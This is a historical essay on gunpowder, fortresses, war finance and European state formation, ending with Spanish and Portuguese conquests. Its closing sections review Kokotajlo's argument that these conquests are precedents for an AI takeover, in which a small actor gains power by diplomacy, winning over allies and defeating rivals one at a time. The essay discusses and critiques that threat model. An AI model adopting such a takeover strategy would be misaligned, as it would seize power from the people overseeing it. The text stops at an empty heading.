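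States that knew about the new guns did not always adopt them quickly. A Venetian ambassador described the French guns to his government in June 1492, but Venice did not begin making its own until May 1496. Florence was still casting old-fashioned bombards in 1496 and did not fully abandon them until 1498. Even with dozens of new guns, it failed to take the rebel city of Pisa in 1499.

The Italian evidence also complicates Rogers's argument about large states. Pisa and Siena made French-style guns, and the Orsini, a Roman noble family, reopened their foundry after rivals used such guns against them. A small power could cast a few good cannon, but only the major states could assemble and move a full siege train.

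### How the bastioned fortress worked

The fifteenth-century architect Francesco di Giorgio Martini wrote that anyone who could balance defence against attack would be "more a god than a human being". The eventual solution combined fairly simple changes.

The first defence against cannon was earth. A cannonball cracks stone, and enough cracks bring down a wall, but packed earth absorbs the blow. Defenders began by piling earth against their existing walls. Later they built thick earth ramparts faced with brick or stone, which were also wide enough for the defenders' own heavy guns.

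Engineers also made the walls lower, so that gunners had less to hit. But a low wall is easier to climb, so they dug a wide ditch and sank the wall into it. Attackers who reached the bottom of the ditch still had a high wall in front of them, while their gunners in the fields could see only its top.

The hardest problem was protecting the foot of the wall. Defenders on a medieval tower could shoot along the walls on either side but couldn't easily hit enemies directly below them. Defenders on the neighbouring towers couldn't reach all of that ground either, because their lines of fire crossed a little way in front of the tower. This left a sheltered triangle at its foot, where attackers could dig or lay explosives.

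The angled bastion removed this shelter by filling the triangle with the fortress itself. It projected from the wall to a point, and its two front faces followed the lines of fire from the bastions on either side. Guns in the flank of one bastion could then hit anyone who crossed the ditch to attack the next bastion or the wall between them. The bastions therefore had to stand close enough together for their guns to cover one another, and a gap in the circuit weakened the defences on both sides of it.

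The design took a long time to mature. Parker, following the historian John Hale, dates the earliest Italian bastions to about 1450 and the complete system to the 1520s. Weapons and Warfare dates the invention of the angled bastion to 1487, seven years before Charles's invasion. The dates probably differ because historians disagree about which early experiments count. Either way, engineers were working on the design well before 1494. By 1548 the French writer Fourquevaux thought that a town whose defences were more than thirty years old was hardly fortified at all.

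Attackers could no longer expect to batter down the walls and storm in. They usually had to surround a town and starve it, as they had before 1430. Winning a battle in the open field also mattered less, because well-fortified towns could keep fighting afterward.

### Siena: walls without enough soldiers

The new fortresses were extremely expensive, and the expense led to the fall of the republic of Siena. Antwerp began to modernize its defences in 1542, and Mangini and Petroff report that the cost permanently strained the city's finances and weakened its ability to defend itself in the 1560s.

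Siena built new fortifications in 1553 because it feared an attack by its old rival Florence. It finished them before the enemy arrived but had too little money left to hire enough soldiers. It still held out for about fifteen months. The troops of Cosimo de' Medici, the duke of Florence, reached the walls with Spanish help in January 1554, according to *La Guerra di Siena*, a page on an Italian culture ministry website. Rickard (2015), in *Battle of Marciano, 2 August 1554*, dates the surrender to April 1555. Mangini and Petroff are therefore wrong to say that Siena surrendered quickly.

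Siena had French support, and the French commander Blaise de Monluc defended the city skilfully. But an army allied with Siena, under Piero Strozzi, lost the battle of Marciano in August 1554, and afterwards nobody could break the siege. Welsh writes in *The cruel siege of Siena* that guns could not take the city, which fell because of hunger and terror. Florence got the city, and the Emperor kept several of its ports.

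The fortifications kept the besiegers from taking Siena by force, as their builders intended. But they only gave the city more time, and it needed an army to use that time. A richer state could have paid for both fortifications and an army. The best available defense against cannon therefore protected large states better than small ones, even though small states needed it more.

| Siege | Approximate length | What forced the surrender or capture |
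|---|---|---|
| Cherbourg, 1418 | 7 months | Hunger |
| Rouen, 1418–19 | 6 months | Hunger |
| Harfleur, 1449 | 17 days | Bombardment |
| Bayeux, 1450 | 16 days | Bombardment |
| Monte San Giovanni, 1495 | 8 hours | Bombardment and assault |
| Siena, 1554–55 | 15 months | Hunger |

These are well-known sieges rather than a representative sample, so their durations don't show the average for each period. The change in how the sieges ended is more informative than exactly how long they lasted.

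### Did the fortresses make armies grow?

Parker claimed in 1976 that bastioned fortresses also caused the growth of European armies. Attackers had to encircle a town, out of range of its guns, and hold off any army that came to relieve it. He argued that this took vast numbers of men, and that the need for them explained the first major increase in army size, in the 1530s, just after the new design matured.

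The geometry partly supports him. The University of Oregon lecture notes *Was there a Military Revolution in Sixteenth- and Seventeenth-Century* describe the siege of 's-Hertogenbosch in 1629, which needed 25,000 men and a ring of siege works 40 kilometres long, or about 625 men per kilometre. If the defenders' guns push a circular ring outwards by one kilometre, it becomes about 6.3 kilometres longer and needs nearly 4,000 more men at the same density.

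The historian John Lynn tested Parker's claim against French armies and rejected it. *Periodizing the Military Revolution Debate* (2014), a blog post, reports that he found army size stayed constant until 1705, whatever kind of fortifications the army faced. This must refer to besieging armies, because France's total forces grew enormously. Lynn attributed this growth to garrisons for a growing number of fortified places and to Europe's recovery from the Black Death, which gave rulers more people to recruit.

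Parker's own figures give Lynn some support. Between the 1470s and the 1550s, the Spanish monarchy's forces rose from 20,000 to 150,000, but French forces rose only from 40,000 to 50,000. If besieging bastioned fortresses required much bigger armies, French forces should have grown more, because France fought repeatedly in regions that had them. The Spanish monarchy had inherited or conquered the Netherlands, Naples and Milan, and would probably have needed more soldiers anyway. French wartime strength usually peaked at 60,000 to 70,000 from the late Middle Ages until the early 1600s, according to a second article on Weapons and Warfare.

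England also fits Parker's argument poorly. He lists the British Isles among the places without bastioned fortresses, yet his figures show England's army growing from 30,000 in the 1590s to 70,000 in the 1650s. Armies could clearly grow for other reasons. The historian Simon Adams emphasizes political rivalries and strategy, and Parker accepted that governments needed better administration before they could raise and supply larger forces.

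But Lynn's explanation doesn't rule out fortresses as a cause of larger armies. He counted 166,000 French troops in France and its frontier forts under Vauban, Louis XIV's military engineer. That is about two-fifths of Parker's estimate of 400,000 for the whole French army in the 1700s, if the two figures are comparable. France needed garrisons that large because it had so many fortified places to hold. Lynn's evidence is strong against the claim that French besiegers needed ever larger armies, but much weaker against the broader claim that fortresses increased the demand for soldiers.

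The army totals are uncertain. The University of Oxford's *Counting Soldiers* explains that rulers recruited most soldiers for a single campaign of six months or even three, so a count depends heavily on its date. Staiano-Daniels, in *Determining Early Modern Army Strength*, found that Saxony's army was large only briefly during the Thirty Years' War. A peak figure can make such a temporary expansion look permanent.

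Fortresses could also strain a government even if its army did not grow. Ayton and Price stress that besiegers had to stay together for increasingly long periods. Keeping an army outside a town for fifteen months, as at Siena, costs about 27 times as much in wages as keeping it there for seventeen days, as at Harfleur. This part of Parker's case survives Lynn's criticism because it depends on the length of sieges, not the number of men involved.

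### Ninety years between the weapon and its answer

Parker now dates the guns to the 1430s and the fortresses built to resist them to the 1520s, a gap of about ninety years. The gap is only about thirty years if measured from Charles VIII's mobile artillery.

France, Spain and the Ottoman Empire gained most before bastioned fortresses restored the defender's advantage. They took land from weaker or more isolated opponents and kept it long afterwards, but none of them came to dominate its strongest rivals. Charles used better guns than any of the three, but he attacked a region where his enemies could copy his weapons and unite against him, and he lost nearly everything he had won within two years. The bastioned fortress came too late for the Byzantine Empire and the kingdom of Granada, which had both been conquered before the 1520s.

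## War, taxes and the growth of European states, 1500–1800

Siena fell because it could not pay for both walls and soldiers. Many social scientists believe that the same pressure, felt across Europe for three centuries, created the modern state. The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state and the state made war". Rulers needed money to fight, so they set up offices to collect taxes. The taxes paid for bigger armies, and neighbours had to build up their own or risk losing territory. *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation*, a rival account that puts the Church at the centre, cites the usual count of as many as 500 independent states in Europe in 1500 and 30 in 1900.

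If Tilly was right, a state with a military lead could use each conquest to pay for the next. Frederick the Great of Prussia came close to doing this. He took Silesia from Austria in 1740 and, according to *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015), more than doubled the province's tax revenue. In the Seven Years' War (1756–63), money from occupied territories covered between a third and a half of his costs.

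Schenoni writes in *Bringing War Back In* that research in many fields has largely validated Tilly's idea. But war alone can't explain why strong states appeared in Europe after 1500. Gennaioli and Voth point out that medieval Europe, ancient China and pre-colonial Bali also had long periods of war without developing such states. Medieval Europe and Bali still need explaining, but China is a poor example because its period of war ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin conquered all its rivals and founded a centralized empire.

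### When money wins wars

Gennaioli and Voth think that war strengthens states only when money helps decide who wins. They call the strength of this effect "money sensitivity" and write it as λ. If two rulers have armies of the same size and revenues of R₁ and R₂, the first ruler wins with probability R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ). Money makes no difference when λ is zero, and the richer ruler becomes more likely to win as λ rises. Gennaioli and Voth treat the military revolution as a rise in λ, because rulers had to pay for cannon, bastioned fortresses, drilled troops and permanent navies.

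In the model, the winner takes the loser's revenue, and the war destroys part of their combined revenue. Suppose one ruler has a revenue of 2, the other has 1, and war would destroy a tenth of the total.

| Money sensitivity (λ) | Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler's expected revenue after a war (2 in peace) | Poorer ruler's expected revenue after a war (1 in peace) | Who gains by attacking |
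|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.35 | 1.35 | The poorer ruler |
| 1 | 67% | 1.8 | 0.9 | Neither |
| 3 | 89% | 2.4 | 0.3 | The richer ruler |

When money has little effect on who wins a war, large fortunes tend to break up, because the poorer ruler has an even chance of winning a prize worth far more than he risks. Wealth tends to become concentrated when money matters a great deal, since the richer ruler is then so likely to win that even a smaller prize is worth a war.

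Rulers can also increase their revenue by taking tax collection away from local nobles, cities and assemblies, but they have to defeat them or buy them off, which costs more in a divided country. When war threatens, extra revenue improves a ruler's chance of winning, but it is also worth less, since the enemy may end up with it and the war will consume some of it anyway.

For two evenly matched rulers, the threat of war multiplies the revenue they would choose in peacetime by 1 + θ(λ − 3)/4, where θ is the probability of war. If war is certain and λ is 1, each ruler raises only half as much as in a peaceful world. The threat increases revenue only when λ is above 3. The model therefore implies that the threat of war reduced revenue in any period when money did not decide wars, which is the opposite of Tilly's claim. The formula is less reliable at high values of λ, where the model may have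 no equilibrium or several. Gennaioli and Voth use a simplified version to study those cases.

In the simplified version, the threat of war makes a cohesive country raise its taxes even when the sensitivity of war outcomes to money (λ) is still too low to make a divided country do so. For the divided country's ruler, reform would be expensive, the war would probably be lost anyway, and the enemy would then take the fuller treasury. So the divided country reforms less than it would in peacetime, while its rival reforms more. But its revenue keeps falling as λ rises only if it also gets much less military strength for its money. If both countries spend equally well, both raise more revenue as λ rises, though the divided one falls behind.

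### Did richer states win more battles?

Gennaioli and Voth tested the idea on 374 battles in Europe between 1500 and 1800, comparing the tax revenues of the two sides. Before 1650, richer powers won less than half the time (some of the other battles were draws), and a bigger revenue advantage did not help them. After 1650, richer powers won more often, and those with the largest advantages were up to three times as likely to win as their opponents.

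Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the revenue advantage raised the richer side's chance of winning a battle from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent. This modest edge accumulates over several battles. If a war consisted of five independent battles, the richer side's chance of winning most of them would rise from 58 to 73 per cent, though it would still lose more than a quarter of such wars.

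The evidence that money became more important is weaker than the graphs suggest. The main regression covers 257 battles, and only 38 of those in the comparison between periods took place before 1650. The estimated effect of revenue is 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterwards. Gennaioli and Voth call the later estimate "highly significant", but it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The uncertainty on each estimate is about twice as large as the difference between them, so the regressions can't show that the effect grew. Richer powers may have had an advantage before 1650 that 38 battles were too few to reveal.

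Battles are also an odd measure of success in an age of fortresses. The soldier and statesman Roger Boyle observed in the 1670s that there were twenty sieges for every battle. Money probably mattered more in a long siege than in an afternoon's fighting, so battle results probably understate its importance. On the other hand, rich states may have won for reasons other than their wealth, such as better administration. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not trying to identify causes.

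### The gap between rich and poor states

The growth in revenue is much easier to establish than its effect on battles. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compiled the central tax revenues of twelve states and converted them into silver. Between the early sixteenth century and the late eighteenth, England's revenue rose more than 60-fold and France's more than 15-fold. Austria's rose more than 20-fold from the middle of the sixteenth century. The revenues of Venice, Poland and the Ottoman Empire lagged behind.

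Some of this growth came from larger populations and higher prices. Karaman and Pamuk measured fiscal capacity, a state's ability to raise tax revenue, by dividing revenue per person by the daily wage of an unskilled worker. In the early sixteenth century, few states collected more than five days' wages per person each year. By the end of the eighteenth, England, France, Spain, Austria and Prussia collected 10 to 20 days' wages and the Dutch Republic more than 20, while Poland and the Ottoman Empire still collected less than five. These gains came before the industrial revolution, so factories can't have caused them.

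Poland fell furthest behind. In 1500 its revenue was half of England's, and by 1780 it was 5 per cent of England's. Since England's revenue had grown so much, Poland's had probably grown too, but far more slowly. Any change to its taxes needed unanimous support in the sejm, the assembly of nobles, and attempts at reform failed.

Gennaioli and Voth see Poland as a country that dropped out of the competition. They classed states as cohesive or divided by their size, their ethnic or linguistic variety and the number of states that had occupied their territory in 1300. After 1650, the tax burden relative to wages fell in a third of the fifty-year periods for divided states and in an eighth of those for cohesive ones, though these calculations rest on about fifty observations. Most divided states fell behind but kept competing. The tax burden of the average divided state still tended to be higher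 when money mattered more in battle, but the increase was about two-fifths as large as in cohesive states.

### Who controlled the money

War put pressure on nearly every European government, but some were much better at raising revenue in response. Karaman and Pamuk found that the best form of government for this depended on the economy. Townspeople were usually more willing than rural landowners to support a central state. War raised revenue most in urban economies where a representative assembly gave townspeople a say, and in rural economies where an authoritarian ruler could override the landowners. Poland had a rural economy and a powerful assembly of nobles, which was a poor combination for raising revenue.

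*Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) explains why so many governments had to change. In medieval Europe, parliaments controlled the extra taxes that paid for wars, but the king alone decided how to spend the money. Parliament had no right to inspect the accounts, so its members were reluctant to pay for a war that might serve only the king's ambitions. This deadlock mattered less when feudal lords supplied most of the soldiers. Once victory depended on cash, either the king had to take control of taxation or parliament had to take control of spending.

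They traced this choice in 101 territories belonging to nine monarchies. All 101 divided the two powers in 1500. By 1789 the crown controlled both powers in more than half of the territories, and parliament controlled both in a tenth. Fewer than 40 per cent, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided the powers. Kings gained both powers more often than parliaments did because kings could deal with one territory at a time, while their opponents had to organise a common defence.

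War made monarchs more likely to try to reduce parliament's control over taxes. After ten years of continuous war, the yearly chance of an attempt was 3.6 percentage points higher than after ten years of peace. Over a decade, that difference would add up to roughly a 30 per cent chance of an extra attempt. Both figures include failed attempts that caused tax rebellions, so they measure how much war increased attempts rather than successes.

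Cox and colleagues also argue that war had this effect only where different people controlled taxing and spending. They can't confirm this statistically, because every territory in their sample began with divided powers. They instead contrast these territories with the Ottoman Empire. The sultan already controlled both, so war enlarged the empire and increased its demands on its subjects without changing who made its financial decisions. The explanation is plausible, but one empire is weak evidence for it.

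Unwilling taxpayers could still evade taxes or revolt after parliament lost its veto, and most absolute monarchs had to let towns and regional assemblies control much of the spending in return for war funds. A government that taxpayers trusted had an advantage. The World (2021) reports that Gary Cox and Mark Dincecco compared ten European powers and found that war hardly increased spending in states without credible budgets. Rulers there demanded labour and conscripts instead.

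Trust also made borrowing cheaper. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, attribute England's success partly to cheap loans, which lenders offered because the crown shared power with parliament. Credit mattered because war took up most of the budget, and a government had to stop fighting if it ran out of money before its enemy did. War accounted for 93 per cent of French spending in the 1650s, 88 per cent of English spending in 1710 and 91 per cent of Prussian spending in the 1770s.

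France faced much the same military pressure as England between 1688 and 1789 but kept its outdated taxes. *Paying for War and Building States* attributes the difference to which groups held power in each country, since people who owed more than they had lent gained little from a state that could service its debts. Foreign threats therefore did not guarantee reform, even in a great power whose survival might depend on it.

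### Border fortresses and free-riding

Mangini and Petroff argue that the cost of bastioned fortresses, as well as taxes, gave cities a reason to join larger states. An invader usually had to take the fortified towns on the border before moving inland, so strong border towns protected those behind them. But an inland town could benefit without paying, and a rich one might prefer to spend the money on its own walls. A state could force every town to contribute and could build the fortresses where they were most useful.

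Allied cities often failed to cooperate on defense. The Hanseatic League, a group of trading towns in northern Europe, won territory from Denmark in the fourteenth century and later gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to defend it. In the Dutch Republic, Delft prevented its rival The Hague from building walls. When Spain threatened the country, Delft suggested burning The Hague down so that the Spanish could not occupy it.

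To test the theory, Mangini and Petroff mapped the defences of 6,378 cities between central France and the Polish-Russian border. Cities that built walls after 1450 were about 65 per cent closer to a border, relative to their distance from the centre of their state, than cities that built them earlier. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because they measured how close a border came to each city at its nearest during a period, and their last period lasts 350 years, which gave borders more time to come near. The French evidence is more direct, because Louis XIV's engineer Vauban built fortresses along the eastern frontier under a central plan.

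They also looked at limestone, which builders needed for both stone and mortar. Before 1450, cities near limestone were more likely to build stone walls. Afterwards this link disappeared, as we would expect if states were paying to move materials to wherever they needed a fortress. (The paper's text gives the wrong sign for this result, but its table agrees with the theory.) But the effect was tiny even before 1450, when a city ten times as far from limestone was only one or two percentage points less likely to build.

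Mangini and Petroff found that areas that built artillery-resistant walls lost more internal borders than other areas did, as small territories merged into larger ones. Their most important result is that this difference appeared only after 1600, although the fortress design had matured in the 1520s. They think the Thirty Years' War (1618–48) explains the delay, because it was the first conflict to threaten nearly every city on their map. But the data do not record who paid for each wall, so the walls may have been a result of consolidation rather than a cause, with states building fortresses in places they had already taken over.

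### The survival of small states

Small states survived the spread of gunpowder in Europe, which is evidence against the idea that it made them impossible to defend. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790. The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to 290 in 1790, which is smaller than many modern cities.

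Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had survived for a century, a large one (bigger than three-quarters of all states) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (smaller than three-quarters of them). This relationship was the same before, during and after the military revolution.

Abramson attributes the pattern to trade. Towns grew rich in a belt running from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and they used their money to hire mercenaries and buy cannon. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Large states formed mainly where there were few such towns. To test whether towns caused small states rather than the reverse, he used climate changes that made some areas better able to feed large populations.

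Counting states in this way gives a tiny principality the same weight as France. It also mixes the effects of war with those of inheritance. Two brothers divided the county of Nassau in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303. Each division reduced the size of the typical state although nobody had lost a war. A small state might also survive because stronger neighbours did not think it worth taking.

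Much of the apparent conflict with the other studies arises because they measure different things. A handful of states could become far larger and richer while hundreds of small ones survived between them. The fall from 500 states to 30 covers the four centuries to 1900, so it includes the unification of Germany and Italy, long after Abramson's data end. Gennaioli and Voth also agree with him that size was a handicap in one respect, since no large state in their data raised high taxes per person. The ability to collect and spend money did help states, and it did not depend on having a lot of land.

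Mangini and Petroff offer another way to reconcile the evidence. They argue that cities that could afford modern walls stayed independent, while large states that failed to defend their borders left a poorly defended interior open to attack. This fits Venice well, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of small territories that were not rich also survived. Their map also leaves out most of Italy, where many of the wealthiest city-states were.

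*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether war drove the territorial expansion of European states and found that it did. This is compatible with the survival of many small states, because a successful conqueror can grow by taking land from other large states. But there is little support for the claim that new weapons made small states unviable before 1790. If they had, large states should have become relatively safer during the military revolution, and Abramson found no sign of that.

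### Several great powers

To gain the most from expensive warfare, a state had to raise money every year, borrow against that income and turn the money into trained forces. Several states learned to do this. Gennaioli and Voth reproduce estimates of the combined size of each state's army and navy. These estimates are as uncertain as other counts of early modern soldiers, but they show large changes in how the states ranked.

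| State | 1550 | 1700 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 163,000 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
| Ottoman Empire | 140,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| England (Britain from 1707) | 66,000 | 191,000 | 188,000 |
| France | 57,000 | 342,000 | 268,000 |
| Dutch Republic | – | 176,000 | 49,000 |
| Austria | 9,000 | 62,000 | 253,000 |
| Prussia | – | 37,000 | 181,000 |
| Russia | – | 52,000 | 427,000 |

Spain had the largest forces in 1550, France in 1700 and Russia in 1780, but none was strong enough to dominate the rest. France had almost a third of the total for these eight states in 1700, but England and the Dutch Republic together had more men, and both were at war with France within two years. Britain had the largest navy in 1780, with 109,000 men. France and Spain, which were fighting Britain at the time, had 147,000 between them.

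The Dutch case shows the limits of good finances. The republic collected more tax per person than any of its rivals, and in 1700 its forces were almost as large as England's. But its population was small, and it could not keep up once bigger countries improved their own tax systems, even though its taxes per person were still the highest in Europe. Its lead in fiscal capacity lasted for generations without giving it control over its neighbours.

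Gennaioli and Voth's model has only two rulers, so one side's defeat leaves a single winner. Europe had about a dozen serious competitors, and several of them often shared the spoils of a victory. When Poland became too weak to defend itself, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

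## Small expeditions in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

In Europe, a state that gained a military lead soon faced several others with similar weapons and comparable revenues. Overseas, much smaller forces seem to have achieved far more. Between 1510 and 1533, Spanish and Portuguese expeditions, most with no more than about a thousand Europeans, helped bring down the two largest empires in the Americas and seized some of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo presented them as precedents for an AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts.

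### Cortés in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, a dozen or so horses and a few cannon. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. Three allied city-states controlled the empire. They taxed the cities they defeated but mostly let them govern themselves.

Cortés's most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcaltecs fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and then joined them. Kokotajlo dates the alliance too late, to 1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital. The Tlaxcaltecs supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to.

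Cortés went on to Tenochtitlan and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In 1520 a Spanish force about twice the size of his own landed under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, defeated Narváez and recruited the survivors. He returned to find the city in revolt, and the Spaniards had to fight their way out at night with heavy losses. Smallpox weakened the city before Cortés's final attack, but it reached the capital only after the Spaniards had left, so it can't explain how he found allies or captured Moctezuma.

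According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors at the siege of 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards had steel weapons and armour, horses and 16 cannon. They also had 13 boats, which they needed to control the lake around the city. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the historian Matthew Restall says Spaniards made up less than 1 per cent of the attackers. Most of the other attackers were the empire's own subjects.

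Cortés's allies decided for themselves whether to fight. In late June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of the allies then went home. They came back in July, once the defenders had started to retreat.

The city surrendered on 13 August 1521, but the Spaniards were still far from controlling Mexico. Restall thinks that Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, one of the three cities that had ruled the empire, were then best placed to dominate the region. Spanish-led armies, still mostly native, campaigned in and around the former empire for another 26 years. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. Carballo argues that the allies had expected a familiar kind of overlord, who would collect taxes and otherwise leave them alone, whereas Spain wanted to rule directly.

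Both partners later had reasons to distort the story. Spanish veterans exaggerated their own part in the victory, and the Tlaxcaltecs claimed unbroken loyalty to Spain to protect their privileges. A Tlaxcaltec history presented to King Philip II shows local people giving Cortés turkeys on his arrival, when in fact there was fighting. A map painted by the neighbouring Otomi shows Spanish horsemen beheading people.

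### Pizarro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spaniards. The empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed its emperor and his heir a few years earlier. Two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his retinue and captured him. Atahualpa's nearby troops held back, perhaps because they feared for his life.

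Pizarro gave orders through his captive for months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. The number of Pizarro's Andean allies is uncertain. Guns contributed little beyond the shock of the ambush, and horses and steel mattered more. The military historian John Guilmartin thought the Spaniards "could probably have overthrown the Incas without gunpowder".

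The Spaniards took much longer to gain control of Peru. They installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but he escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Afonso de Albuquerque, governor of Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, usually had about a thousand European soldiers and an unclear number of local allies. He wanted to take the ports that controlled the region's trade rather than conquer its empires. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513. But *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021) dates the capture of Goa to 1510, Melaka to 1511 and Hormuz to 1515,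 and describes a failed attack on Aden in 1513. The Portuguese also failed to take Jeddah in 1517, according to Weapons and Warfare, so they never closed the Red Sea route.

No epidemic had weakened Albuquerque's enemies, and they already had guns. His main advantage was at sea. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Gunboat Diplomacy*, attributes European naval superiority to cannon that could sink ships, hulls sturdy enough to withstand the smaller Asian guns, and rigging that let a ship sail closer to the wind.

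The Portuguese advantage on land was smaller and did not last. In 1512 Albuquerque's naval guns failed to break a fort near Goa held by the Sultan of Bijapur's men, who had cannon of their own. He won with drilled formations of pikemen and gunners, a method that veterans of the Italian wars had brought. In 1546 a Portuguese official counted more than 130 smuggled cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin. China copied captured Portuguese guns and defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522. De Jesus concludes that any general superiority the Portuguese had on land was limited to the first decades of the sixteenth century.

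A stand-off in 1547 shows the limits of Portuguese power. Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men near Broach to face the Sultan of Gujarat, who had around 5,000. The Gujaratis retreated to draw him inland, so Castro returned to his boats and waited, but they would not attack him there.

At sea, the Portuguese made merchants buy passes, and they plundered, captured or sank ships that sailed without one. They had too few ships to enforce this everywhere, but the trade they controlled was very profitable. In 1518 the king received more revenue from spices than from all of Portugal.

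The famous numbers may be exaggerated. Chroniclers described the defence of Cochin in 1504 as a hundred Portuguese against 80,000 men, or 800 to one. De Jesus gives about 130 Portuguese, supported by Cochin's own small army, against at most 5,000 attackers. That is less than 40 to one, even without counting the local troops.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering a view he attributed to Katja Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, among others. As he summarized it, nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. An AI would therefore have to start with the resources of a great power or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. Growing that fast would require an intelligence explosion in one place, and people who held this view thought an explosion would probably be spread more widely.

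He replied that the conquistadors started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and kept fighting one another. Their technology was better, but it did not make them invincible. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he thought something else must have helped. He guessed that it was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests.

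In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk a few months later, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror needs to defeat only one rival at a time. Each victory attracts allies for the next fight, and a defeated enemy can become an ally too. One commenter suggested that conquest may therefore spread like an epidemic. Once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

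This is a good answer to anyone who compares only the starting forces, but by 1521 Cortés's coalition may have been about as large as the army defending Tenochtitlan. The winning side still needed a great deal of power, though its Spanish leaders did not have to supply most of it. We need to explain how the Spanish came to rule their allies.

Kokotajlo may also have underestimated the technological gap in the Americas. A commenter on his post quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology. Devereaux thinks that horses, steel or disciplined formations could each have given an invader an overwhelming advantage, and that a Roman or Han Chinese army would have had many of the same advantages had it been able to cross the ocean. If he is right, the conquests of Mexico and Peru show what a very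 large lead can do. Albuquerque would then be the only one of the three commanders with a modest lead, at least on land, and he gained the least territory.

### Did disease do most of the work?

Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo's post, arguing that Old World diseases were the main cause of the American conquests. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas.

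Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque succeeded without help from disease, and that Cortés had gone a long way before smallpox arrived. He argued that even an epidemic that killed 90 per cent of the population would not have evened the odds, because an enemy a thousand times as strong as the invader would still be a hundred times as strong after losing nine-tenths of its strength. He also noted that, as far as he knew, the Black Death had not let small bands of adventurers take over European governments.

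Barnett answered that a society which loses that many people may also lose its ability to act together, so its strength could fall by much more than its population. Kokotajlo partly accepted this and limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He dropped this limit after reading three history books.

The timing supports Kokotajlo on the first half of the Mexican campaign. It doesn't settle the case of Peru, where the epidemic probably caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease may also have mattered more after the victories than before them. Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were much stronger than the Spaniards in 1521, but repeated epidemics killed their people over the following decades while settlers kept arriving from Spain. That would help explain why the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies.

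### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denied that he had picked only the successes. The three conquerors came from the same small part of Europe within about thirty years, which would be a strange coincidence if they were just lucky. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he predicted that there would be a third case and went looking for one. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were no others of that size for Spaniards to fail against.

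But Spaniards did fail against smaller opponents. Asked about this after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Some of the failed expeditions were much like the successful ones. Two years before Cortés landed, Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had fought beside Pizarro in Peru, led about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States, starting in 1539. He conquered nothing and died on the way, and about half of his men survived.

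Poor equipment and inexperience don't easily explain De Soto's failure. He captured local chiefs, as Pizarro had captured Atahualpa, but no chief could give orders to the whole region. The Maya were also divided among many small states, the last of which held out until 1697. Cortés and Pizarro attacked empires that already collected tribute from millions of people, many of whom resented it. Small expeditions did much better where they could take over or break up an existing system of rule than where they would have had to build one.

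### Sharman's critique

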